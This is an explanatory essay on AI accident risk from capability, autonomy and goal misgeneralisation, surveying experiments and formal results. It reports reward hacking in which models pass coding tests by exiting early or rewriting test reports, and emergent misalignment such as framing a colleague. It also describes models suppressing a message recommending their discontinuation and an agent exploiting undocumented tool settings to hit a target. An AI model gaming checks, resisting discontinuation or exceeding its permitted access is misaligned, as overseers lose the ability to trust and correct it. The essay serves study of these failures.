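# How scaling, autonomy and goal misgeneralisation are said to combine in AI accident risk

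## The three risk drivers and what multiplying them means

An AI accident occurs when an AI system causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, usually trace serious accidents to three drivers: models grow more capable, they act for longer without supervision, and they may competently pursue a goal nobody chose.

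Writers on the subject often add that the drivers make one another worse. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that rising capabilities and autonomy may soon "massively amplify AI's impact". Such claims can mean at least three things: that an accident needs all the drivers at once, that each driver raises the effect of the others, or that their effects literally multiply, so that a doubling from one and a tripling from another make a sixfold rise. These meanings are easy to confuse, and they have different practical consequences. If the effects multiply, halving any one factor halves the whole risk, whereas if they add, it halves only that driver's contribution.

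### The terms

The definition of an accident above follows *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses the word for unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from machine learning systems. If someone asks an office assistant program to remove duplicate entries from a shared calendar and it deletes next month's meetings, that is an accident. A disgruntled employee who uses the same program to wipe the calendar is misusing it.

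Accidents are defined by the absence of human intent, so some authors include deliberate power-seeking by an AI. The forum post *Proposal* urges using the label for the risk from unaligned AI in general. Usage is not settled, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts AI systems that pursue the wrong goals under "misalignment" and keeps "accidents" for a separate list of things that make every other risk worse. Another post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that people take "accident" to mean unforeseen and blameless. That is a fair worry about the word, but the definition implies neither, since a developer can foresee an accident and be negligent about it.

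**Scaling** is growth in model size, training data and computing power, together with the rise in capability that follows. A small model can suggest the next word on a phone keyboard, while a far larger one trained on far more text can draft the whole message. **Capability** is what a system can do when it tries. A translation app that can translate a tenancy agreement into Polish has that capability even if nobody opens the app. **Propensity** is separate from capability and refers to how likely a system is to attempt a harmful action when it could.

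**Autonomy** is how long a system acts, and with how much access, without a human checking its steps. An email assistant that drafts replies for approval has little autonomy. If the same assistant is allowed to send replies overnight without approval, it has more, although the model itself is unchanged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the autonomy people grant a system from how reliably the system exercises it, since a system can have broad permissions and still do badly on long tasks. Researchers measure this reliability with the **time horizon**, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

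**Goal misgeneralisation** is competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose a company trains a household robot to carry dirty cups from the table to the sink, and in every training home the only cups on the table are dirty. In a new home the robot clears away the clean cups set out for dinner, quickly and without breaking any. Its training fitted "clear the cups" just as well as "clear the dirty cups", and it learned the wrong one. (Researchers have produced the same pattern in small trained systems.)

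Two other failures can look similar to an observer. If the robot drops the cups because the kitchen is unfamiliar, it is simply incompetent, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls capability misgeneralisation. If the designers reward the robot whenever a camera detects an empty table, and it sweeps the cups onto the floor, the problem is **reward misspecification**, meaning that the training objective fails to express what the designers want. The sweeping is **reward hacking**, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. In the dinner case, the objective could have been flawless, because every reward the robot received was for correctly removing a dirty cup. Specifying the goal perfectly therefore does not rule out this kind of failure, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*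 (2025) also points out.

The distinction affects how the drivers combine. Ngo and his co-authors consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the result of each action and one that scores how good that result would be. Better prediction should reduce incompetence, but if the scoring part is biased, it also makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A more dexterous robot breaks fewer cups but also clears away more of the clean ones. So extra capability does not obviously raise the overall risk of accidents, because it lowers one kind of risk and raises another. Which effect is larger depends on whether the goal is right.

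### Four ways to combine drivers

In a **sum**, each driver contributes its own amount of risk regardless of the others. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for estimating and monitoring AI risk, treats total risk as roughly the sum of the risks from datasets, hardware and models. It acknowledges that these components may interact, and its rating and calibration procedure absorbs the interactions into the three parts. This is a reasonable way to account for them, but it isn't evidence that the risks actually add, because any total can be split into three numbers that sum to it.

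In a **conjunctive model**, disaster requires every one of several conditions, whereas in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions or routes is enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a conjunction of three conditions. The AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. If all three are necessary, we can infer that loss of control won't happen when one is missing, but we can infer very little about what happens when one increases. A car, for example, needs both petrol and a charged battery to start, but a fuller tank does not make it start any better.

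A **separable product** is much more specific. Each driver multiplies risk by a factor whose size does not depend on the other drivers. If any factor can fall to zero, a separable product also implies a conjunction, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying everything together. A single action can have lasting consequences even if the system stops running, and a system with no direct access to tools can still do harm through people who act on its output. They think anyone who wants a zero in one variable to make the whole score zero should justify that for the particular pathway, which seems right.

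In many risk formulas, the multiplication signs do not mean that the factors literally multiply. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but says the sign "merely indicates interaction". Its everyday example is a car crash, where you can reduce the risk by driving more slowly, choosing safer roads or wearing a seatbelt. This example is helpful even if a seatbelt does not cut the danger by the same fraction at every speed. A later version by Hendrycks, reproduced in *The Missing Variable* (2025), is meant literally. It multiplies probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability for each hazardous event, then adds up the results.

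Finally, risk has a **threshold**. It stays low until the drivers jointly pass some level, then climbs steeply. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this with an S-shaped curve, and stress that they have not calibrated its shape or coefficients.

### One example, two scales

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident over some period. If higher capability alone raises that to 2%, and more autonomy alone raises it to 3%, what is the chance with both?

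If the effects add, capability adds one percentage point to a 1% baseline risk and autonomy adds two, giving 4%. If they combine as a separable product, capability doubles the baseline risk and autonomy triples it, giving 6%. The other two patterns do not determine a figure.

| Pattern | Neither | Capability only | Autonomy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Separable product | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
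| Threshold | 1% | 2% | 3% | far higher, if the combination crosses the threshold |
| Conjunction, with each driver wholly absent or present | 0% | 0% | 0% | anything above 0% |

The conjunction row does not match the example's numbers, but that alone does not refute conjunction. Any real baseline system already has some capability and some autonomy, so all four cells can satisfy the conditions.

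Suppose the answer is 6%. Whether the drivers interact then depends on the scale used. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out a formula for each scale, which statisticians use to analyse trials of two treatments at once. On the probability scale, the risk with each driver alone is subtracted from the risk with both, and the baseline is added back: 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 percentage points, which is an interaction. On the multiplicative scale, the risk with both is multiplied by the baseline and divided by the product of the two single risks: (6 × 1) / (2 × 3) = 1, which means no interaction. Taking logarithms turns the multiplying into adding, so the logarithm of sixfold is exactly the logarithm of twofold plus the logarithm of threefold.

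If the answer had been 4%, the probabilities would show no interaction, but the ratio would be 0.67, which is a negative interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when both factors are causes of the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales. A claim that the drivers interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

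For decisions, the probability scale usually matters most. Across 1,000 deployments, granting autonomy in the 6% case causes 20 extra accidents with the weaker model and 40 with the stronger one. On a logarithmic scale the two increases are equal, because the risk triples both times. For decades, epidemiologists have debated which scale to use, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* cites Rothman and others for the view that the additive scale makes more sense. The standard example is smoking and asbestos, whose combined effect on lung cancer exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Reducing either exposure therefore also removes some of the risk people attribute to the other.

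Joint effects don't have to equal either the sum or the product. *Power for tests of interaction* covers ten patterns, from joint effects below the sum to joint effects above the product. In the example, 5% would fall between the sum and the product, and 9% would be above both.

### Products that are true by definition

Probabilities also multiply in a **chain-rule product**, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both, and so on. Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has this form. Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it proves permanent, and call this two-step version an accounting identity.

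The chain rule lets us write accident risk as a product of conditional probabilities whether or not the drivers' effects multiply. Suppose an accident requires a wrong goal, a harmful action given that goal, and a failure to stop the action given both. The baseline system might have chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. A more capable model might learn the right goal more often, but act more effectively and be harder to stop when it learns a wrong one. Its chances might be 40%, 25% and 20%, for a risk of 2%. More autonomy alone might give 50%, 30% and 20%, for a risk of 3%. With both, the chances could be 40%, 50% and 30%, giving the 6% expected if the effects multiply. They could equally be 40%, 50% and 20%, giving the 4% expected if the effects add. Calling the risk a separable product adds the empirical claim that capability raises risk by the same factor at every level of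 autonomy.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the expected severity of the harm. They assume that automation does not change the probability of failure. They admit that this assumption can be wrong, because highly automated deployments may attract more careful testing, or may process more decisions and so run into more unusual cases.

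Their illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. They take a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that failure becomes harm, and infer a 0.98 chance of failure. This treats the single loss that occurred as the expected loss, so the 0.98 deserves little weight. Better oversight, cutting the 0.9 to 0.15, would reduce the expected loss to about $74 million. Better testing, cutting the 0.98 to 0.1, would reduce it to $45 million. If the factors are separable, doing both gives 0.1 × 0.15 × $500 million, or $7.5 million. If engineers test less carefully once they know a human will approve unusual orders, the factors are not separable and the true figure is higher.

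Nine months later, Srivastava (2026) dropped the assumption in *R-BED* and made every factor conditional on the whole configured system, including its tools, permissions and controls. As a result, the formula can't be refuted, but it also can't be used to work out the combined effect of two changes from the effect of each alone.

### What would tell them apart

The direct test is a **factorial experiment**, which varies each driver while holding the others fixed and measures the risk in every combination. Two drivers at two settings give the four cells of the table, and three drivers give eight. The risk measured with every driver at its higher setting shows whether their effects add or multiply.

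Because accidents are rare, this takes many runs. Showing that risks do less than multiply takes more runs than showing that they do more than add. On a rough calculation for the example, if the true joint risk is 6%, about 1,150 runs per cell would put the result two standard errors away from the sum. If the true joint risk is 4%, ruling out the separable product would take closer to 5,000 runs per cell.

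Testing for conjunction requires a condition in which one driver is truly absent, to see whether the risk disappears or only shrinks. Testing for a threshold requires more than two settings of each driver. For example, the risk might follow an S-shaped curve on which each driver multiplies the odds (the chance of an accident divided by the chance of none) by a fixed amount. With both drivers turned up, the curve predicts a 5.9% risk and the product predicts 6%, a difference no affordable experiment would detect. If both drivers are turned up by the same step again, the curve predicts 28% and the product 36%. After a third step, the curve predicts 71% and the product an impossible 216%. A separable product of probabilities can therefore describe only the low end of the range.

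The closest thing to such an experiment on language models is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It independently varied twelve features of a test environment, across 23 models and 11 environments, and collected 628,653 samples. It counted actions that people would disapprove of, such as an assistant suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it. Instructions to act independently, and a conflict between the model's goal and what the humans wanted, were among the features with the largest effects. On the odds scale, capability and a wrong goal also interacted, since the effect of goal conflict tended to grow with model capability, though this varied a lot between models.

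It is weak evidence for the larger claim. Capability was not assigned at random, and the stronger models also differ from the weaker ones in their training and their makers. Some of the largest effects came from recent Claude models in a scenario about buying computer chips, where the "unsanctioned" behaviour was often to ask the user for clarification instead of sending a time-sensitive email. The researchers also had to tune their environments until bad behaviour appeared. Their statistical model gives each of the twelve features a separate effect on the odds, with no terms for combinations, so they assumed that the features multiply the odds and did not test it. Someone could probably test it with the published samples, since the features varied independently.

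Even a clear 6% result would not show what mechanism produced it. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative pattern points to a particular biological mechanism, and the same caution applies to software. A more basic problem outside the laboratory is that developers tend to give long unsupervised tasks to their strongest models and short supervised ones to the rest, so ordinary accident records have few entries for strong models on short supervised tasks or weak models on long unsupervised ones. Those are the two middle columns of the table, and without them there is nothing to compare the 4% and the 6% with.

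## Trained systems that pursued the wrong goal

The household robot that clears away clean cups has a real counterpart in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and an algorithm makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, so it matched what the designers wanted.

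During training, the coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent (a system that acts in an environment) trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the end reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Going right had earned the full reward in every training level, and it seems to be easier to learn than finding the coin.

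An agent that runs to the right will still hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that just moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's lead of under four percentage points may only reflect better dodging. The researchers were promoting their own proprietary fix. They also scored the game differently from the original experiment, though one of the original authors told them their scoring was reasonable.

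Langosco and colleagues could prevent the failure fairly easily because they knew what to vary. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels was enough to make agents much better at going for it, and larger shares helped further. The failure was harder to prevent in mazes. An agent trained to find cheese placed anywhere within a region in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

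The CoinRun agent had learned two wrong goals. Its network has one output that picks actions and another that estimates how much reward is still to come, which the training algorithm uses to evaluate the actions. The estimate was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it each of the 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the estimate was highest. The part of the network that picks actions had therefore learned to go right, while the part that estimates reward had learned something closer to being at the wall.

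### What counts as pursuing a wrong goal

The formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path τ through a new environment. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent that is maximising some reward function R. On the other, it comes from a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

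p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The sums run over all candidate reward functions and rules, and η is the weight each candidate has before anyone sees the path. A trained system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. One can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward function the system appears to be pursuing.

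Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of 0.07. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and the prior weights are hard to choose. The conclusion about CoinRun therefore rests on observing the agent's behaviour.

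*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence that such agents have anything like goals. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape from mazes, then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs, whereas agents that had simply broken down outside training would have chosen erratically. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different target, which suggests that later training won't reliably remove a wrong goal.

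In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add to the definition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting with a little extra tuning. Otherwise they count the failure as incompetence. A more recent formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), also requires robust capability both in training and in the new setting.

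If the definition of goal misgeneralisation includes capability, then the claim that it needs a capable system is true by definition, and no experiment can support it. Experiments can only test whether more capability makes wrong goals more common or more harmful.

### Planning better towards the wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues argue that capability makes wrong goals more harmful in systems that plan. A better world model (the part that predicts the results of actions) prevents botched plans, but it also helps the system reach whatever outcomes a biased scoring part overrates. PlaNet, a 2018 example of such a system, generates many possible sequences of actions and favours those with the highest predicted reward. Ngo and colleagues conclude that techniques which normally improve generalisation may do nothing, or do harm, when the goal is wrong.

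A small calculation shows when the harm wins. Say a system carries out its plans successfully with probability q, and has the wrong goal in a share w of new situations. A botched plan costs b, and a successful plan for the wrong goal costs g. The expected harm is

(1 − q) × b + q × w × g

Raising capability, q, increases expected harm only if w × g is larger than b. With b = 1 and g = 5, the break-even point is a wrong goal in 20% of situations. If the goal is wrong in 10% of situations, improving q from 50% to 90% reduces expected harm from 0.75 to 0.55. If it is wrong in 40%, the same improvement raises expected harm from 1.5 to 1.9. Capability and wrong goals multiply in the term q × w × g, but the total can't be written as one factor for capability times another for wrong goals, because capability lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

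We can't tell from the CoinRun experiment which case we are in, because it didn't compare a weaker agent with a stronger one. Langosco and colleagues trained the same type of network for 200 million steps each time and varied only how often the coin moved. Their agent also had no separate world model to improve. The experiment does show that a competent system can have the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

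We need two further facts to apply the calculation. One is whether a competent failure does more harm than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which typically incurs little or no penalty. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties. For this agent, the competent failure was much more harmful, so g was well above b.

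The other question is whether w itself changes as systems get more capable. Shah and colleagues come closest to varying capability, using a grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. The trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, and the agent keeps learning throughout. At first it rarely chops any, so the world stays full of trees. Its reward rises as it gets better at chopping, but then it clears every tree in most copies of the world and earns almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent had nothing left to learn from.

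In this example, harm clearly did follow competence, but the agent's competence rose with its amount of training, and more of the same training also corrected the goal. The example therefore supports a narrower claim than "capability makes wrong goals worse", namely that a system can become competent enough to do damage before it has learned why the behaviour is damaging. The regrowth rate determined whether the damage was temporary or permanent.

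In another of their grid worlds, Shah and colleagues varied how long the agent ran, which is closer to autonomy. The agent earned reward for apples, lost it when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having, and then let it run for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, but it kept gathering shields afterwards at the expense of apples. The longer run was the only change, and by destroying the monsters the agent created a situation its training had hardly covered. An agent trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

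### Training against the worst case

The fixes so far depend on someone noticing what training has left ambiguous. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model for this. GPT-4 Turbo identified the confusion between the cheese and the corner in 80% of queries, and training on its preferences improved the maze agent in seven of the ten settings tested. It did not help in the setting that corresponds to CoinRun, where the cheese was always in the corner during training.

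In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds the informative situations automatically, and they proved a result about when ordinary training fails. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal there can fall short of the best possible reward by more than some amount C. A maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are. In the result, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, β is their share after deployment, and rewards are scaled so that an agent's total lies between 0 and 1.

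Ordinary training maximises the average reward, but in practice it stops a small distance ε short of the best possible average. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is good enough to pass training, pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment, and falls more than β × C short of the best achievable reward there. In training, the policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, every deployed level is distinguishing and C is 0.8, a policy can be within 0.02 of perfect in training and lose more than 0.8 after deployment.

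The alternative is to minimise **regret**, the gap between the reward a policy gets and the best reward any policy could have got. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where this gap is largest, and the agent trains on those. The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its reward after deployment will be within ε of the best achievable on any mix of the available levels. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels.

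The first theorem concerns what is possible, not how likely training is to find the bad policy, which depends on what the network learns easily. Contrary to the worry about better world models, the theorem also implies that better optimisation can remove a wrong goal, provided that training includes at least a few situations that expose it. A stronger training process has a smaller ε, and once ε falls below α × C, a policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level no longer passes training. If no training situation exposes the wrong goal, as in the main CoinRun experiment, no amount of optimisation will help.

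The experiments used three small grid worlds, two in which a mouse looks for cheese and one in which it collects keys to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the other, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun does not hold generally. Training for much longer made ordinary training slightly more robust in one of the cheese worlds, as the argument about ε predicts. The regret-based methods usually did better. When the wrong goal was "go to the corner", all of them worked at a share of 1%, and some at lower shares. The best one worked in every world at every share above zero.

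That best method, however, relied on a program that solved each level exactly, which gave the adversary the true regret. Without such a program, the adversary has to estimate the best achievable reward, and the simplest estimate is the highest score so far on that level. This estimate worked poorly in the world of keys and chests, where most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and the distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, agents seldom got a high score by chance, so the estimates were biased and the adversary mostly failed to pick out the distinguishing levels. The most flexible adversary then did worse than ordinary training.

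The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, which it won't have if the designers misspecified the objective for unusual cases. If no distinguishing levels come up, the adversary can help only if it can create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that more capable systems would make better adversaries, so the protection should improve as the danger grows, but they did not test this.

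### Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks

The best-known case in language models starts with reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that models which learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this kind of spread **emergent misalignment**. Because Anthropic's model and most of its training set-up are private, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* in March 2026.

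The researchers trained four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on hard programming problems. They rewarded the models mainly for passing tests, which had three flaws. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by quitting with a success code before the checks ran, or by changing the test report to read "passed". In one version, the prompt described these cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention cheating, but the model had already been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as fake blog posts and news articles, that described the cheats. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training without the flaws.

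All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the cheats were in the prompt. Only the two Olmo models, and not the two GPT-OSS models, learned to cheat from the documents alone. Golechha and colleagues then gave the models tests unrelated to programming contests and measured the share of answers that a strict grader (another language model) judged misaligned. A third version, which combined the documents with the prompt by mistake, produced some of the worst individual answers.

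| How the model knew about the cheats | Olmo, 7 billion parameters | Olmo, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Documents (two runs each) | 12.8% and 10.0% | 6.3% and 5.7% |
| Documents and prompt | 10.1% and 14.8% | 5.6% |

These overall rates are too low because Golechha and colleagues dropped two of the six original tests as unsuitable for open models but still divided by six to get the published averages. Averaged over the four remaining tests, the 12.8% becomes about 19%. This does not affect the comparison between models.

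The misbehaviour also varied widely between tests. The model with the 12.8% average framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues describe their result as consistent cheating with inconsistent misalignment, which seems fair. They suggest several reasons why Anthropic's result may have been clearer. One is that open models may associate cheating with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does.

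They had less success with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it won't generalise from cheating to broader bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported clearer results, but in the reproduction the highest rates on two of the tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. The reproduction used one small model and a single run per prompt, so it is only weak evidence against the method. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite an earlier experiment in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

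The cheating came from a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the tests accepted wrong programs and the models scored highly. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a system that has misgeneralised its goal scores *badly* on the reward, because it is pursuing something else. The later behaviour is closer to goal misgeneralisation, since nobody rewarded the models for framing colleagues. But to call it that, we should be able to name a goal that fits both the training and the new behaviour. "Pass the tests by any means" explains the cheating but does not obviously explain the framing, and a single goal is hard to reconcile with rates of 65% and 2.5% in the same model. More likely, a misspecified reward taught the models a bad habit, which then spread to some situations but not others.

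Real language models may often be ambiguous in this way. Shah and colleagues considered InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned "be informative" when its designers wanted "be informative unless that is harmful". But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may have favoured the bad answer. Shah and colleagues left open which explanation was correct.

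### Whether larger models do it more

Shah and colleagues asked in 2022 for studies of how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale. The closest language-model equivalent of CoinRun came four years later. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn rewards either by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They then tested the models with the options shuffled.

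Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model got 67% right when the options had been shuffled in training as well. Some models could evidently still do the maths. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. According to a language model that graded the reasoning, this model reached the right solution and then chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A stricter check, which only looked for the right number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%. This is goal misgeneralisation even on the demanding definition, because the model could plainly do the intended task.

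Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were less likely to choose A instead of solving the problems. The figure fell from 66% to 10% at 7 billion parameters and 5% at 14 billion, and the larger models kept most of their accuracy. Since nothing in the reward favoured solving the problems over choosing A, the difference must come from what the larger models had already learned or from how they learn. However, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, so Mishra and colleagues are right that size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

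Emergent misalignment, by contrast, mostly increases with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on computer code with security flaws, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The insecure code worsened answers to unrelated prompts more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and training on reckless medical advice instead gave a correlation of 0.90. But the trend for code depends heavily on a few very large models. Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

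Schreiber and Goldstein could also prevent the effect in five of the seven affected runs on code by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They could never do this for medical advice, which is much closer in content to their test questions. That fits with *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which found across twelve settings that the misbehaviour weakens as prompts get further from the training data, with distance measured by the model's internal activity before the training starts.

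These results may not conflict. In the maths experiment, a correct solution was available and a stronger model could find it. With insecure code, every training example was bad, so a model that learns broader lessons from its data had only bad lessons to learn. On this view, greater capability would help when training leaves the goal ambiguous and hurt when the training is wrong. The Llama result is a problem for this explanation, as are the results for the Olmo models in the table above, where the larger model did worse with the prompt and better with the documents.

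*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to hit performance targets and compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two families. The larger model was less safe in one family and safer in the other. With OpenAI's gpt-oss, the larger model behaved unsafely in 12.5% of the cases where the smaller one had been safe. With Qwen3.6, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one had failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%. Two pairs of models are a small sample. The gpt-oss models differed because the smaller one ran its tools on their default settings and accepted the output, whereas the larger one read the tools' source code, found settings and undocumented options it could exploit, and used them to reach the target.

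## A proof that capability makes a wrong objective dangerous

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions we should expect any sufficiently capable agent to do harm by pursuing its target too well, as the larger gpt-oss model did. Unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, the agent will do worse than one that acts at random.

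### The set-up

The proof starts with a designer who has preferences about outcomes. An outcome is a complete history, such as every request, log file and test result a coding agent will ever see. The true reward represents these preferences by scoring each outcome between −1 and 1. The designer can't write the preferences down exactly, so the agent works from a substitute, the **proxy reward**, such as a count of passed software tests or a neural network trained on human ratings.

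The proxy is a **fixed consequentialist objective**. "Consequentialist" means it scores only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. Rewarding a system for curing cancer is consequentialist, while training it to imitate oncologists is not. "Fixed" means the designer sets the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

The main theorem covers only two levels of capability. A fully capable agent knows how likely each outcome is under every policy and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. At the other extreme, an uninformed policy, such as an untrained neural network with random weights, contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences.

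Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The higher one, V₀, is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy. The lower one, V̄, is the best expected true reward an agent can get by fully optimising a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between them, V†. In their example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

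The same researchers revised the lower value in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They call the earlier version problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. They now base it on a course of events with no connection to human preferences. In a computer game where players have spent years building a city, this might be a random arrangement of blocks. The change doesn't affect the theorem, because under the theorem's conditions any outcome chosen without regard to preferences has the same expected reward.

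### How many bits a safe objective needs

The theorem has two further conditions. Which outcomes the agent can bring about must be independent of which outcomes are good, and the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. If a fully capable agent nevertheless performs at V† or better, then

I ≥ (1 / p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ/2)

Here I is the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, which sets a minimum on how many bits about preferences the designer has to convey. The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the unrelated reward function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities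 are:

D(a, b) = a × log₂(a / b) + (1 − a) × log₂((1 − a) / (1 − b))

It follows that if the designer conveys fewer bits than the right-hand side, the agent's expected performance is catastrophic.

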